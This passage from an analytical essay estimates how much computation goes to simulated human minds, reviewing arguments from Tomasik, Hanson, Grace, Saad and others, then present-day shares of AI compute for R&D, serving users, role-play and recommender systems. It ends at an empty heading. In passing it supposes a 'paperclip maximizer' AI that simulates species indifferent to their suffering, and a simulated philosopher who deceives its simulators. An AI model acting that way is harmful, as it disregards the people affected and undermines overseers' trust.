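Bostrom doesn't estimate how much computing would go to ancestor simulations. Tomasik (2016) needs such an estimate in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* to decide whether altruists should try to help beings alive soon or to influence the very distant future. If Earth's present exists in many short-lived simulations, a deed that helps people and animals now is repeated in all of them, but one aimed at the distant future works only in the original, because the simulations end too soon.

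His key parameter, *F*, is the fraction of all future computation that goes to simulating planets on the verge of colonizing space. He measures computation in years of typical human experience rather than in raw operations. *F* includes the experience of animals as well as people, on alien planets as well as Earth. It leaves out simulations with only a handful of people, such as a one-night party staged for a visitor from the future.

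Tomasik says that *F* might be close to 100% or below 10⁻¹⁵, and he uses 10⁻⁶ in his calculation. He supposes that ancestor simulations of all kinds make up 10⁻⁴ of future experience, for instance because there is a 0.05% chance that posthumans devote 20% of it to them. He also assumes that 1% of those simulations cover the period just before space colonization. He says 10⁻⁴ is probably too high as a best guess but defends it as an average, since a small chance of a very large share raises the average. The share of raw operations would probably be lower still, because simulated worlds may contain more experience per operation than other calculations.

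His ratio of the value of far-future action to the value of near-term action is

*L*/*S* = *T* × *D* / (*E*/*N* + *F*)

Here *T* is how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience than a unit of near-term experience, not total operations as before. Tomasik sets it at 10⁴ because future experience may be more intense and easier to control. *D* is a discount of 10⁻³ for the difficulty of steering events so far away. *E*/*N* is the experience on Earth over the next century or two divided by all the experience that an average civilization will later compute. Tomasik thinks this ratio may be below 10⁻³⁰, and the table uses exactly 10⁻³⁰.

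| Fraction of future experience in simulations of worlds like ours (*F*) | Simulated copies of our period for each original | Value of far-future action relative to near-term action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10³¹ |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 10²¹ |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10¹¹ |
| 10⁻⁶ (Tomasik's value) | 10²⁴ | 10⁷ |
| 1 | 10³⁰ | 10 |

With Tomasik's own value, far-future action is still ten million times as valuable, but without simulations it would be a trillion trillion times more valuable than that. Once *F* is well above *E*/*N*, a bigger future doesn't raise this ratio, because the number of simulated copies grows with it. Very long simulations would lower *F*, because they would spend most of their time on what happens after space colonization. Tomasik discusses a case in which this makes *F* 10⁻²⁰, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that the true value is that small.

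Simulated copies outnumber originals by at least ten billion to one in every row except the first, while *F* ranges over 20 orders of magnitude. Tomasik's 10⁻⁶ is, as he says, a guess about what posthumans will want. It is useful mainly for showing how much depends on a number that nobody knows how to estimate well.

### Taking the argument to heart

Carlsmith has doubts about what someone who accepts the simulation argument should believe. The usual version adds a future full of simulations to our ordinary picture of the world and concludes that we can't tell which of the people in that picture we are, but often we can. Suppose a world government allowed only simulations of squid-people with tentacles. There would be vast numbers of simulated beings, but anyone with hands would know they weren't one of them. Realistic ancestor simulations differ from this case only in degree, because the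 simulators would have lost countless details of the past, such as which books stood on your shelf.

Carlsmith thinks the simulation argument works better as a comparison between whole worlds, and that pointing at a bookshelf is not a good way to prove that you aren't simulated. In one world, you and your bookshelf belong to the original history, and your descendants simulate people with other bookshelves. In each of the others, you and the same bookshelf are in one of the simulations. Before looking at any evidence, there is little reason to think that particular bookshelf is more likely to be in the original history than in any one of the simulations. If there are a million simulations, the worlds in which you are simulated are together about a million times as probable as the one in which you aren't.

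This version depends on how likely we consider various worlds before seeing any evidence, which is hard to judge. It can also lead us to dismiss strong evidence. Suppose all our science showed that simulations are impossible. Someone could still propose a civilization that runs a trillion trillion simulations of worlds whose science shows the same thing. Unless we considered such a civilization at least a trillion trillion times less likely to begin with, the number of simulations would outweigh the evidence. Carlsmith takes this as a reason to be cautious about this whole style of reasoning.

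Another difficulty is that our evidence about computing power comes from the world we see, which might be simulated. Bostrom replies that if we are in a simulation, simulations exist, and if we aren't, we can take the evidence at face value and the argument holds. Carlsmith objects that the second case assumes we are not simulated, so it can't give us a reason to believe that we are.

Carlsmith disagrees most sharply with Thomas (2021), who argues in *Simulation Expectation* that we are much more likely to be in a simulation than not. Suppose you begin 1% confident that humanity will run 300 million ancestor simulations and 99% confident that it will run none, and haven't considered that you might be simulated. You then accept that, if there are 300 million simulations, you are 300 million times as likely to be in one of them as in the original history. If you keep the original odds of 1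 to 99 between the two unsimulated futures, you must become more than 99.9999% confident that you are simulated. Carlsmith understands Thomas's reasoning this way. But you could instead stay 99% confident that there are no simulations and divide the remaining 1% between being simulated and being in the original history before humanity runs the simulations. You would then give the first about a 1% chance and the second about 3 in 100 billion. Both responses are consistent with the argument, but Carlsmith finds the second more attractive.

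Under the second response, anyone who accepts the argument and still believes that they live in the original history has to regard a future with enormous numbers of people who can't tell that they are simulated as almost impossible. Bostrom likewise concludes that unless we are in a simulation now, our descendants will almost certainly never run simulations of their ancestors. The argument gives no reason to expect few uploads who know that they are uploads, such as those working in a virtual office, because they aren't in a position like ours.

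## Who would want simulated humans, and how many

Someone who owned enough computers to run trillions of human minds might not want to run any. The economist Robin Hanson approaches the question by looking at how much attention people today pay to the past. Interest in most periods fades as they recede. If it fades faster than the population grows, simulations of us may never outnumber us, however many people there eventually are.

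### Fading interest in the past

Hanson's model uses these quantities:

- *g* is the rate at which the population grows. It stays the same forever.
- *a* is the fraction of people at any time who are ancestor simulations. It also stays the same, and Hanson starts by assuming that such simulations already exist.
- *b* is how fast interest in a period falls as it recedes, relative to population growth. If *b* is 1, interest halves each time the population doubles. If *b* is 2, it falls to a quarter.

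Take the present population as 1. After time *t* the population is eᵍᵗ, and *a* × eᵍᵗ of those people are ancestor simulations. The share of them set in our time is proportional to e⁻ᵇᵍᵗ, and multiplying this by *bg* makes the shares of all past times add up to one. The number of simulated people set in our time is then *abg* × e⁻⁽ᵇ⁻¹⁾ᵍᵗ. Adding this up over the whole future, from *t* = 0 to infinity, gives

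F = ∫ abg e⁻⁽ᵇ⁻¹⁾ᵍᵗ dt = ab / (b − 1)

F is the number of simulated people set in our time for each original person. Someone who seems to live now has an F / (F + 1) chance of being simulated, as in Bostrom's formula. The growth rate *g* cancels out, so the chance is the same whether the population doubles every decade or every millennium.

In both of Hanson's examples, interest in the past falls by about 12% every time the population rises by 10%, so *b* is 1.2. If 10% of people at any time are ancestor simulations, F is 0.1 × 1.2 / 0.2, or 0.6, and the chance of being simulated is 37.5%. If only 0.1% are, F is 0.006 and the chance is about 0.6%.

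The total stays finite because interest in our time falls faster than the population grows. Each doubling of the population brings twice as many ancestor simulations but cuts the share set in our time to 44% of what it was, so the number set in our time drops by 13%. If *b* were 1 or less, that number would never drop, and nearly everyone who seemed to live now would be simulated. The table gives the chance of being simulated for other values of *b*.

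| Fall in interest relative to population growth (*b*) | 10% of people are ancestor simulations | 0.1% are | One in a million is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 0.2% | 0.0002% |
| 1.2 | 37.5% | 0.6% | 0.0006% |
| 1.01 | 91% | 9% | 0.01% |
| 1.001 | 99% | 50% | 0.1% |

A millionth of a planetary-mass computer's computation would be enough to make almost all human-type lives simulated. In Hanson's model, however, a small share of computation usually also means a small share of lives, because the simulators divide their attention across a past that keeps growing longer.

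Hanson also considers a delay. If nobody can make ancestor simulations until *c* units of time from now, the sum starts at *c* instead of 0, and

F = ab / (b − 1) × e⁻⁽ᵇ⁻¹⁾ᵍᶜ

The exponent is negative because the delay removes the years in which interest in us would have been highest. Suppose the population doubles ten times before the simulations start. If *b* is 1.2, the last factor is a quarter, so in Hanson's first case F falls from 0.6 to 0.15 and the chance of being simulated falls from 37.5% to 13%. After a hundred doublings the factor would be about one millionth.

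### How fast people forget

Hanson's evidence comes from how often books mention particular years. World population doubled roughly every 40 to 60 years over the last century, while mentions of 1880, 1900, 1920, 1940 and 1960 declined much faster than population grew. The Long Now Foundation's *Presentism in Google Books* quotes researchers who found the same pattern in Google's collection of scanned books. Mentions of 1951 rose sharply in that year, stayed high for three years and then halved over the next fifteen. Mentions of more recent years peak higher and fall faster, halving in ten years for 1973 compared with 32 for 1880.

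If interest halves in 15 years and population doubles in 40 to 60, *b* is between about 2.7 and 4. F is then 1.3 to 1.6 times *a*, so the chance of being simulated is not much higher than the fraction of people who are ancestor simulations at any one time.

But mentions of a year are a rough measure of interest. Each book in Google's collection counts once, whether it has ten readers or ten million. The collection also contains many scientific and medical journals, which may inflate mentions of recent years because scientists mostly cite recent work. And the steep early drop matters less to the model than what happens over centuries. Anders Sandberg analyzed the decline more carefully, and Hanson took his analysis to show that interest still falls faster than population grows a century after the date.

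Hanson's *Sim Argument Confidence* (2020) extends the comparison back to the farming era, when population was about half as large with each millennium further into the past. Hanson thinks interest in stories and games about the past drops faster, with far less than half as much interest in the year 500 as in 1500. He makes an exception for ancient Greece, Rome, China and Egypt, which were more like us and influenced us more. A reader who checked Google searches found ancient Rome about as popular as the First World War, and the Middle Ages three times as popular. How memorable a period is may therefore matter more than its age, and nobody knows how memorable ours will be.

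Interest might also stop falling. A physics textbook written a billion years from now will still have to describe protons, and a history of physics will have to cover the people who discovered them. If physical limits stop economic growth after a modest number of doublings, a history that covers every doubling will give more than 1% of its space to the last few centuries. If the population grows a trillion trillion times larger, 0.1% of it consists of ancestor simulations, and 1% of those are set in our time, there would be 10¹⁹ simulated people for each of us. Hanson's formula, with the same 0.1% and *b* at 1.2, gives 0.006.

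The prediction therefore depends on whether interest keeps falling forever, which we can't determine from a century or two of books. Hanson's defenders could reply that most study of history involves no simulation. A textbook can explain who discovered the proton without recreating anyone's mind, so a steady 1% share of pages need not imply the same share of simulated people.

Simulations that need very little computation could also outweigh the trend, because a few enthusiasts could make more simulated people than everyone else put together. For example, if a civilization used 0.1% of its computation for minds on ancestor simulations that needed a thousandth as much per person as other minds, about half of its people would be in ancestor simulations. With *b* at 1.2, someone who seemed to live now would then have a 75% chance of being one of them.

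There is no obvious way to cut the computation a thousandfold if the simulated people are to have minds. Simulators can simplify the scenery, but Bostrom expects brains to take most of the computation. Hanson thinks that a fully conscious simulated person would take nearly as many resources to support as one of the future people paying for the simulation.

### Misled minds and useful minds

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, builds on this similarity in cost. She argues as follows:

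1. The simulated people who matter here are those whom someone has misled about where they are in the universe.
2. A misled mind costs about as much to run as a mind that knows where it is.
3. Minds that know where they are have far more uses, so a civilization will spend much less on misled ones.
4. For an average place and time, then, most of the minds that think they are there are right. Grace guesses that they outnumber the misled ones by at least a thousand to one.
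5. For most people in our position to be simulated, simulators would have to favour our position over the average one by a factor of more than a thousand.
6. Ancestors have some appeal as a subject, but it isn't clear that they have that much.

An upload who works in a virtual office and knows it is virtual counts among the useful minds. Grace also rejects the argument that someone will surely simulate us because doing so would take so few resources. A civilization with finite resources can choose from an astronomical number of projects that each need very little, and it will carry out only a few of them.

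In one reply, an original civilization simulates 100,000 others, of which 100 wrongly believe they are original and the rest know they are simulated. Most civilizations are then right about their status, but of the 101 that think they are original, 100 are wrong. In response, Grace again asked why anyone would devote so many more resources to misled minds than to minds in touch with the real world.

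Another reply compares population sizes. Suppose 10¹² humans live before ancestor simulations become easy to run, and their civilization later creates 10¹⁸ virtual minds. Even if only 1 in 10,000 of those minds is simulated in Grace's sense, 10¹⁴ minds are misled, and about 99% of the people who believe they live before the age of simulations are wrong.

The arithmetic in this example is correct, but it assumes that simulators would favour our period, which Grace doubts. Every misled mind is simulated as living among the first 10¹² humans, so there are 100 simulated people for each original. Across all minds, there is one misled mind for every 10,000 others, so the simulators in the example favour our period by a factor of a million. If they spread the misled minds evenly over everyone who ever lives, our period would get 10⁸ of them, and only one in 10,000 people who seem to live now would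 be simulated.

Some of Grace's critics accept that burden and argue that our period is exceptional. The people who build the first advanced AIs may greatly interest whatever comes afterwards. A civilization also has only one such period, as far as anyone knows, so even a few simulations of it would leave its inhabitants unsure whether they are in a simulation.

One participant guessed that simulations for science or trade make up more than 1/100,000 of a weighted total of minds across everything that exists, which isn't strictly a share of computation. The participant also guessed that perhaps half of these simulations are set roughly in our time. "Trade" here means deals between civilizations that can't communicate, each of which works out what the other would do and acts on it. Ordinary ancestor simulations, the participant thought, might make up less than a trillionth of the total. The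 participant warned that doubts about the whole line of reasoning matter more than any of these figures.

Half of 1/100,000 is five times Tomasik's guess of one in a million for simulations of worlds like ours. The two numbers are close, but this is weak evidence because neither is based on a measurement. The dispute with Grace over whether we are simulated makes little difference to human minds' share of computation. Grace guesses that misled minds get at most about a thousandth of the computation that goes to minds, and her critics' examples use no more than that, so neither side's argument requires simulated ancestors to use much of the future's computation. A large share for human minds would have to come from human-type minds that know where they are, such as uploads.

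### History and entertainment

In Hanson's August 2020 Twitter poll on Bostrom's argument, 40% of respondents said that Bostrom was wrong and other options existed. The rest divided about equally between living in a simulation, a future without the ability to make many simulated people, and a future without interest in simulating people from our era. When people instead estimated the chance of each option, the median was 0.11% for living in a simulation, 16% for lack of interest, and 347% for inability. The last figure exceeds 100% because the curve Hanson fitted to the answers wasn't limited to valid probabilities. Hanson expects a lack of interest, pointing out that people today spend very little time simulating the lives of typical farmers or foragers.

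A historian might want to run many simulations. Records of most lives are incomplete, so recovering the past would require trying many versions of it and keeping those that matched the surviving evidence. Someone who wanted to know why a war started would rerun the years before it with small changes. Advanced AIs might be curious about their own origins, just as humans are curious about how life on Earth began even though they have little in common with the first cells.

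But most of the people in such a simulation might not need minds. Chatbots already imitate people well enough to pass for them in conversation. If the course of events depends mainly on a few decision-makers, a historian could simulate those few minds in full and use imitations that need much less computation for everyone else. A simulated Earth with a thousand full minds would contain one eight-millionth as many minds as a full simulation of everyone alive today.

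Entertainment could use far more computing, since the number of runs grows with the audience and people keep wanting more games. But Hanson expects our descendants to adapt to their own world and to prefer stories about creatures like themselves. He also thinks they may have incomes near subsistence. If running a conscious character cost as much as supporting a person, a game with a hundred of them would use up the incomes of a hundred people. Characters without minds would be much cheaper, and players of today's games are content with them.

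Our world also seems an odd choice for a game. *Our Reality*, an essay about why someone might simulate us, points out that people who play games set in the past spend more time as kings than as peasants. It also treats our world's plotless history and unrelieved suffering as evidence that it wasn't made for entertainment. Games set in more exciting worlds could still have conscious characters, who would add to the share of computation that goes to human minds.

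### Research

Research can justify large simulations whether or not they contain minds. *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (Saad, 2023) considers simulations that model at least tens of thousands of minds and their interactions. Researchers could use them to study how societies recover from disasters, how values change, or how a new policy might work before anyone tries it on living people. A model of nuclear winter could improve the chances of recovering from a real one even if nobody in the model was conscious.

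Saad thinks that, unless a catastrophe or strict regulation halts technological progress, there is a more than 90% chance that people will run thousands of such simulations within the next century for research, entertainment or economic purposes. He gives about a 60% chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible. If they do, he gives about a 60% chance that people will intentionally run them on a large scale, about a 40% chance that people will run them on that scale without realising that the minds are conscious, and about a 25% chance that neither will happen.

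The first two outcomes overlap, because people could run some simulations knowingly and others unknowingly. Saad puts their combined chance at 75% if conscious simulations are feasible, or 45% overall. These figures are one philosopher's judgements, but he separates the demand for simulations from the demand for minds, which most other arguments about simulation do not. He expects most large social simulations to contain no conscious minds, even in futures where simulated minds outnumber humans.

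A thousand simulations of 10,000 people each would contain 10 million minds. If each mind took 10¹⁵ operations per second and all of them ran at once, they would need a quarter of the computing power of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. They would need only one part in 10²⁰ of the planetary-mass computer's power. A research programme that looks enormous today could therefore use a negligible share of a later economy's computing power, unless researchers' demand for simulated human minds grew along with their computers.

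Some research might need real minds. A civilization with plenty of computing power that is bad at philosophy could simulate other civilizations, wait for one to make progress and copy the results. In the discussion of Grace's argument, one participant objected that it would be simpler to run a single philosopher. Another answered that philosophers depend on the people around them, and that a philosopher in an obviously artificial setting might try to deceive the simulators. People who believe they are working for themselves have less reason to deceive them. But this purpose doesn't need many runs, because the simulators can stop once they have an answer they trust.

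### Predicting other civilizations' AIs

*Our Reality* proposes that the simulator is a "paperclip maximizer", an AI that gathers resources for a goal of no value to humans. As it spreads through space, it may meet AIs that other species built. If it knew what kinds to expect, it could decide how much of its resources to put into weapons, and it might make deals with AIs it hadn't met. To find out, it would simulate many species until they built an advanced AI, and record what kind they built. It would not care about the simulated people or mind if they suffered.

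This gives an AI that doesn't care about humans a reason to run human-type minds, which history and entertainment may not. But the runs are a sample, and each additional run improves the estimate less. If half of all species build AIs that want to expand, about 10,000 runs are enough to estimate that fraction to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, and about a million to get within a tenth of a point. The planetary-mass computer could run a million human histories in a tenth of a second at 10³⁵ operations each, or in 15 seconds at 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations each.

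A simulator would need more runs to learn about rare kinds of AI. If one species in a billion builds an especially dangerous kind, the simulator might want many billions of histories. Another commentator, writing about Hanson's model, thought predicting aliens was valuable enough for an intergalactic civilization to devote millions of stars to it. Ten million stars would be one ten-thousandth of a galaxy with 100 billion stars, and one ten-millionth of a thousand such galaxies.

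*Our Reality* also lists reasons the proposal may be wrong. Advanced AIs might be able to predict one another without simulating anyone's history. They might estimate directly what evolved species tend to build, or find ways to simulate the period leading up to advanced AI without conscious observers. Intelligent life might be so rare, and the universe expanding so fast, that an AI would never expect to meet another.

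Readers disagreed about how much detail the simulator would need. One pointed out that engineers don't simulate cars and aircraft molecule by molecule, since simpler models predict what they want to know with a tiny fraction of the computation. A simulator could run many more histories with the same computation if it simplified them, perhaps with no conscious beings in them. Another reader thought the simulator might need to simulate little more than the brains of the people who directly build the AI.

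Elsewhere, a defender of detailed simulations replied that small events can have large effects. A death in Ghana, for example, could upset someone who trains AI systems there and slightly change the resulting AI. On this view, the simulator has to model almost everyone. But the same sensitivity makes any single detailed history a poor guide to what another species will do. If the simulator only wants to know how often each kind of AI appears, these small effects may average out over many less detailed simulations.

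### Minds as by-products

Simulated people might also appear without anyone wanting them. Generative models, such as the language models behind chatbots, produce text or other data similar to their training data. If an advanced model has to simulate people to predict what they will do, every company, government or AI that uses it for such predictions would create simulated people as a side effect. The number of simulations could be enormous, because it would grow with the model's use in ordinary work rather than with anyone's curiosity about the past.

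It is uncertain whether an AI's models of people would contain minds. A Go program considers millions of positions that never occur on the board, and an AI planning a negotiation may consider millions of replies that nobody will ever give. It could predict most of those replies without creating a mind. Companies also have a strong incentive to reduce the computation each prediction takes, and they already run language models with as little as they can. If consciousness takes extra operations that don't improve the prediction, companies will tend to remove it.

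If predicting human behaviour well does require a human-type mind, cutting costs won't remove the minds, and prediction could become the largest use of simulated humans. Saad gives a 40% chance that people will run conscious simulations without realising it. In that case, the owners of the computers might report that none of their computing simulates humans when much of it does.

### Bacteria and bigger minds

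Whatever the purpose of the simulations, more computing power need not mean more simulated humans, because its owner could always study something more complex instead. In an online discussion about what superintelligent AIs would simulate, one participant compared humans to bacteria. People don't use their computers to simulate as many bacteria as possible, and the participant argued that a civilization able to simulate more than a universe full of humans would likewise simulate fewer, much more complex beings.

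The participant who had proposed the simulations replied that he had never expected AIs to use all their computing power on humans, and that they wouldn't use it all on bacteria or other superintelligent AIs either. He expected them to simulate slices of the whole universe, with the most detail where it most affects later events. A human brain would get far more computation than the inside of the Earth. He thought simulating the exact weather would be a waste, because it takes so much computation and changes history so little, and the simulator could even out most random events by running the same period several times.

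Both could be right, because AIs could run a great many simulated humans as objects of study and still give them a negligible share of their computing. Similarly, biologists have worked for decades on simulating the nematode worm, though nearly all the world's computers do something else. The bacteria argument makes a large share unlikely but has little bearing on the number of simulated humans.

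It also applies only to owners who want to learn something. An owner who wanted to create as much well-being as possible might prefer simple minds to complex ones. *The Utility Maximizing Complexity of Conscious Beings* considers a friendly AI that adjusts the complexity of the minds it runs to maximise their total well-being. If simple minds produce more well-being for the same resources, someone who uploads to such an AI may wake up without most of their memories and identity, because the AI has used the computation to create simpler, happier beings.

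If well-being grows with the square root of the computation a mind uses, replacing one human mind with four that each use a quarter of the computation doubles total well-being, because each has half the well-being of the original. If well-being grows with the square of the computation, merging two human minds into one that uses their combined computation also doubles the total. Human-sized minds maximize total well-being only if well-being per operation peaks at about the size of a human brain, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

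So an owner who wants well-being in general may have no more reason to run human minds than one who wants paperclips. Saad expects much of the potential good in the future to lie in large virtual paradises, but humans would use much of their computing only if the owners cared about humans in particular. The most obvious owners of that kind are uploads who want to keep living, and people who want their friends and children to live with them.

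## What AI computation is used for now

As far as anyone knows, no computation is currently used to run human minds, because no one has been uploaded and no program is known to contain a human-type mind. But the owners of AI chips do use computation to imitate humans and predict their behavior. Company accounts and studies of chatbot users give a rough idea of how much.

### Experiments, training and customers

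AI developers use much of their computation for research and development (R&D) rather than for serving users. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on computation for R&D and $1.8 billion on inference, which means running finished models for users. These figures come from press reports of documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs over.

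By 2025 the split between R&D and other uses was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Two other figures are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's R&D computation that year, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the company's whole cloud bill at $16.3 billion, which would make R&D about 55% of the total.

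Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. It filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026, and The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks down that spending by use, partly with its own estimates.

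| Developer and period | R&D and internal use | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 73% | about 27% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least 51% | at most 44% for paying customers, 5% for free users |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 27% for paying customers, 7% for free users |

Anthropic says that its customers want more computation than it has, so the 27% partly reflects how it chose to ration a scarce supply.

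Most R&D computation goes to experiments, unreleased models and synthetic data (training text that models generate), rather than to the final training runs of the models that companies release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) calculates the cost of each released model's final training run from the number of operations it needed, the speed of the chips, the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice and their rental price. These runs made up 9.6% of R&D spending on computation at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax.

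These are all shares of spending, which can differ from shares of operations. A final training run keeps its chips busy, whereas experiments leave them idle between runs or after a failed job. A dollar spent on experiments therefore buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final training run.

The largest developers also use only part of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI at the end of 2025 add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million H100 chips. That is 38% of the total if 16 million were in operation, or 51% if 12 million were. Epoch AI lists likely uses for the rest, including smaller developers' language models, image and video generation, biology, robotics and recommender systems.

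Recommender systems choose which posts and advertisements to show each person by predicting what that person will respond to. They model human behaviour statistically, but contain no characters and hold no conversations. Meta owned about 10% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and outside analysts thought in mid-2025 that its recommender systems used about half of Meta's share. On those figures, Meta's recommender systems use about 5% of the world's AI computation. Meta may have shifted chips towards its AI lab since mid-2025, but Google also runs large recommender systems.

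### What people ask chatbots to do

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort ChatGPT users' messages by topic. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* gives the shares for some of the study's smaller categories: 4.2% of messages concerned computer programming, 1.9% relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% games or role-play. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 0.4% is 10 million.

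OpenAI's summary of the study puts 11% of usage under "Expressing", which covers personal reflection, exploration and play. This category is based on what the user wants, and it includes every message that neither asks for information nor requests a piece of work. It can therefore include someone telling ChatGPT about a bad day without asking it to play a friend, so the 11% doesn't necessarily contradict the figures above.

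Claude's users role-play about as rarely. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) analysed a random sample of about 4.5 million conversations from free and Pro accounts, using Clio, a tool that classifies conversations without showing them to staff. In 131,484 of them, or 2.9%, people came to Claude for emotional or psychological needs, such as advice, counselling or company. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of the sample, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1%.

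The 2.9% figure leaves out some persona-playing. Before looking for emotional conversations, the researchers removed all requests to create content, including stories and fictional dialogue, because they regarded these as uses of Claude as a tool. This excludes, for example, a novelist who has Claude write both sides of a lovers' quarrel, even though the novelist is asking it to imitate two people. The researchers also dropped role-plays with fewer than four messages from the user. Anthropic adds that people may behave very differently on services built for companionship.

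Other definitions give higher numbers. University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* describes a later Anthropic study of a million conversations, in about 6% of which users asked for personal advice. More than half of those conversations concerned health or careers, and only 12% concerned relationships. People seeking advice are usually talking to the ordinary assistant, so the 6% figure is little help in estimating how often Claude plays another character.

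### Far more role-play on OpenRouter

OpenRouter passes requests from apps and developers to models from many companies. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, 2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) of its traffic. It found far more role-play among open models, which anyone can download and run, than among closed ones. Role-playing games accounted for 58% of the role-play tokens. The rest came from other creative dialogue, such as chatting with a persona or writing a story together.

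The difference comes partly from who uses OpenRouter. Its users choose their own model, and many are developers whose apps may exist only for role-play. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual role-play and forbids sexually explicit content. Aubakirova's category also includes story-writing, which Anthropic's researchers removed.

Counting tokens instead of conversations widens the gap. Suppose every message is 100 tokens long, so one question and its answer take 200 tokens. In a longer chat, the app usually sends the whole conversation back to the model with each new message, and the model processes all of it again. Five exchanges therefore take 3,000 tokens, and 50 take 255,000. If 0.5% of conversations were role-plays with 50 exchanges and the rest had five, role-play would make up 30% of tokens.

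Those lengths are invented, and Anthropic reports that chats with 50 or more messages from the user were unusual. Operations also rise less steeply than tokens, because a provider can store its work on the earlier text and reuse it. Still, a use that is rare among conversations can take a much larger share of computation. Programming can also take a much larger share of computation than of conversations, since a coding agent may work for hours on one request.

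### Simulating people on purpose

Companions and game characters only have to be convincing, but researchers have also built agents that are supposed to behave as real people would. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, O'Brien and colleagues put 25 characters in a small virtual town. A language model controlled each character, and a program stored the character's experiences as text, retrieved the relevant ones and had the model plan its day. The researchers gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. The characters passed on invitations, and five of the 12 invited came. The researchers tested whether the characters seemed believable, but did not compare the town with a real one. Simulating two days cost thousands of dollars in tokens.

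Park, Zou and colleagues made that comparison with individuals in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave a language model the transcript of each interview. The model then answered questions from a long-running social survey as that person. The participants took the survey themselves, then took it again two weeks later, because people don't always give the same answer twice. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own. For example, if someone repeated 80% of their answers, the model would get 68% right.

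This is a fairly easy test, because a two-hour interview covers many of the attitudes that social surveys measure. The digital twins that Gupta described failed a different test. Companies mostly want answers to new questions, and an agent that does well on familiar survey questions can do badly on those.

These projects use little computation. Even if each of the 18,189 trials in MatrAIx's main evaluation took a thousand requests to a language model, the total would be about 18 million requests, less than 1% of the messages ChatGPT receives in a day. Commercial surveys of simulated consumers may be larger, but there are no public figures for their computation use.

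### A rough estimate of the present share

The strict definition used here counts computation in which a model plays a human or human-like character because someone wants that character. It covers companions, role-play and simulated survey respondents, though the simulated respondents use too little computation to affect the total. The loose definition adds recommender systems and every other reply by a language model, on the grounds that the model is playing the Assistant in those replies. Both totals are estimated shares of AI computation at the end of 2025.

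The five large developers account for 38% of AI computation. Serving users takes 27% of their computation in the low estimate, which is based on Anthropic's accounts, and 50% in the high estimate, which is based on OpenAI's. Role-play is 0.4% of use in the low estimate. The high estimate puts it at 0.5% of use but assumes that a role-play conversation takes ten times as much computation as an average one, so role-play takes about 5% of the computation used to serve users.

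The high estimate also relies on three guesses: a tenth of everyone else's AI computation runs language models for users, half of that tenth is used for role-play, and half of the developers' R&D computation is used to generate text that models write as the Assistant or another character.

| Use | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play with the five developers' models | 0.38 × 0.27 × 0.004 = 0.04% | 0.38 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 1% |
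| Role-play with other language models | left out | 0.62 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 3% |
| Strict total | 0.04% | 4% |
| All replies by the five developers' models | 0.38 × 0.27 = 10% | 0.38 × 0.5 = 19% |
| All replies by other language models | left out | 0.62 × 0.1 = 6% |
| Text that models write during R&D | left out | 0.38 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10% |
| Meta's recommender systems | 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% | 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% |
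| Loose total | 15% | 40% |

The loose total already includes role-play, because the two rows for all replies count it. If only 12 million H100-equivalents were running, the rows for the five developers would rise by a third. The calculation treats shares of spending and of chip capacity as if they were shares of operations. It also leaves out ordinary servers, phones and laptops, and including them would lower every figure.

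Three-quarters of the high strict total comes from role-play on other companies' models, for which the evidence is weakest. OpenRouter's users may not resemble other people who use open models, and nobody has published how much of the world's AI computation goes to running such models. If the true fraction is a hundredth instead of a tenth, the strict total falls from 4% to about 1.3%. The loose total depends less on such guesses than on whether a chatbot is imitating a human when it fixes a bug.

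### Human customers set the mix

Nearly all of this computation is done because humans pay for it or companies hope they will. Companies use recommender systems to sell advertising. Chatbots answer as a polite assistant because people find that easy to talk to. If one AI had another check a proof, they would not need politeness or small talk, and they could use a format other than English if it took less computation. The proportions in the table are therefore a poor guide to what AIs would compute if they ran the economy for their own purposes.

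AIs could continue some of their imitation of humans even after they stop serving customers. Today's models learn from text that humans wrote, and their successors might keep using human-like characters out of habit or because changing a working system is risky. But later models could learn mainly from text and experience that AIs produce. AI 2027 forecasts that the leading AI company will eventually use 35% of its computation for experiments run by AIs and 20% for generating synthetic training data, with a smaller share for outside customers.

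The mix of uses can also change quickly while humans are still the customers. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold, but the maximum share of its computing bill that could have gone to serving paying customers fell from 44% to 27%.

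## Forecasts of the number of digital minds

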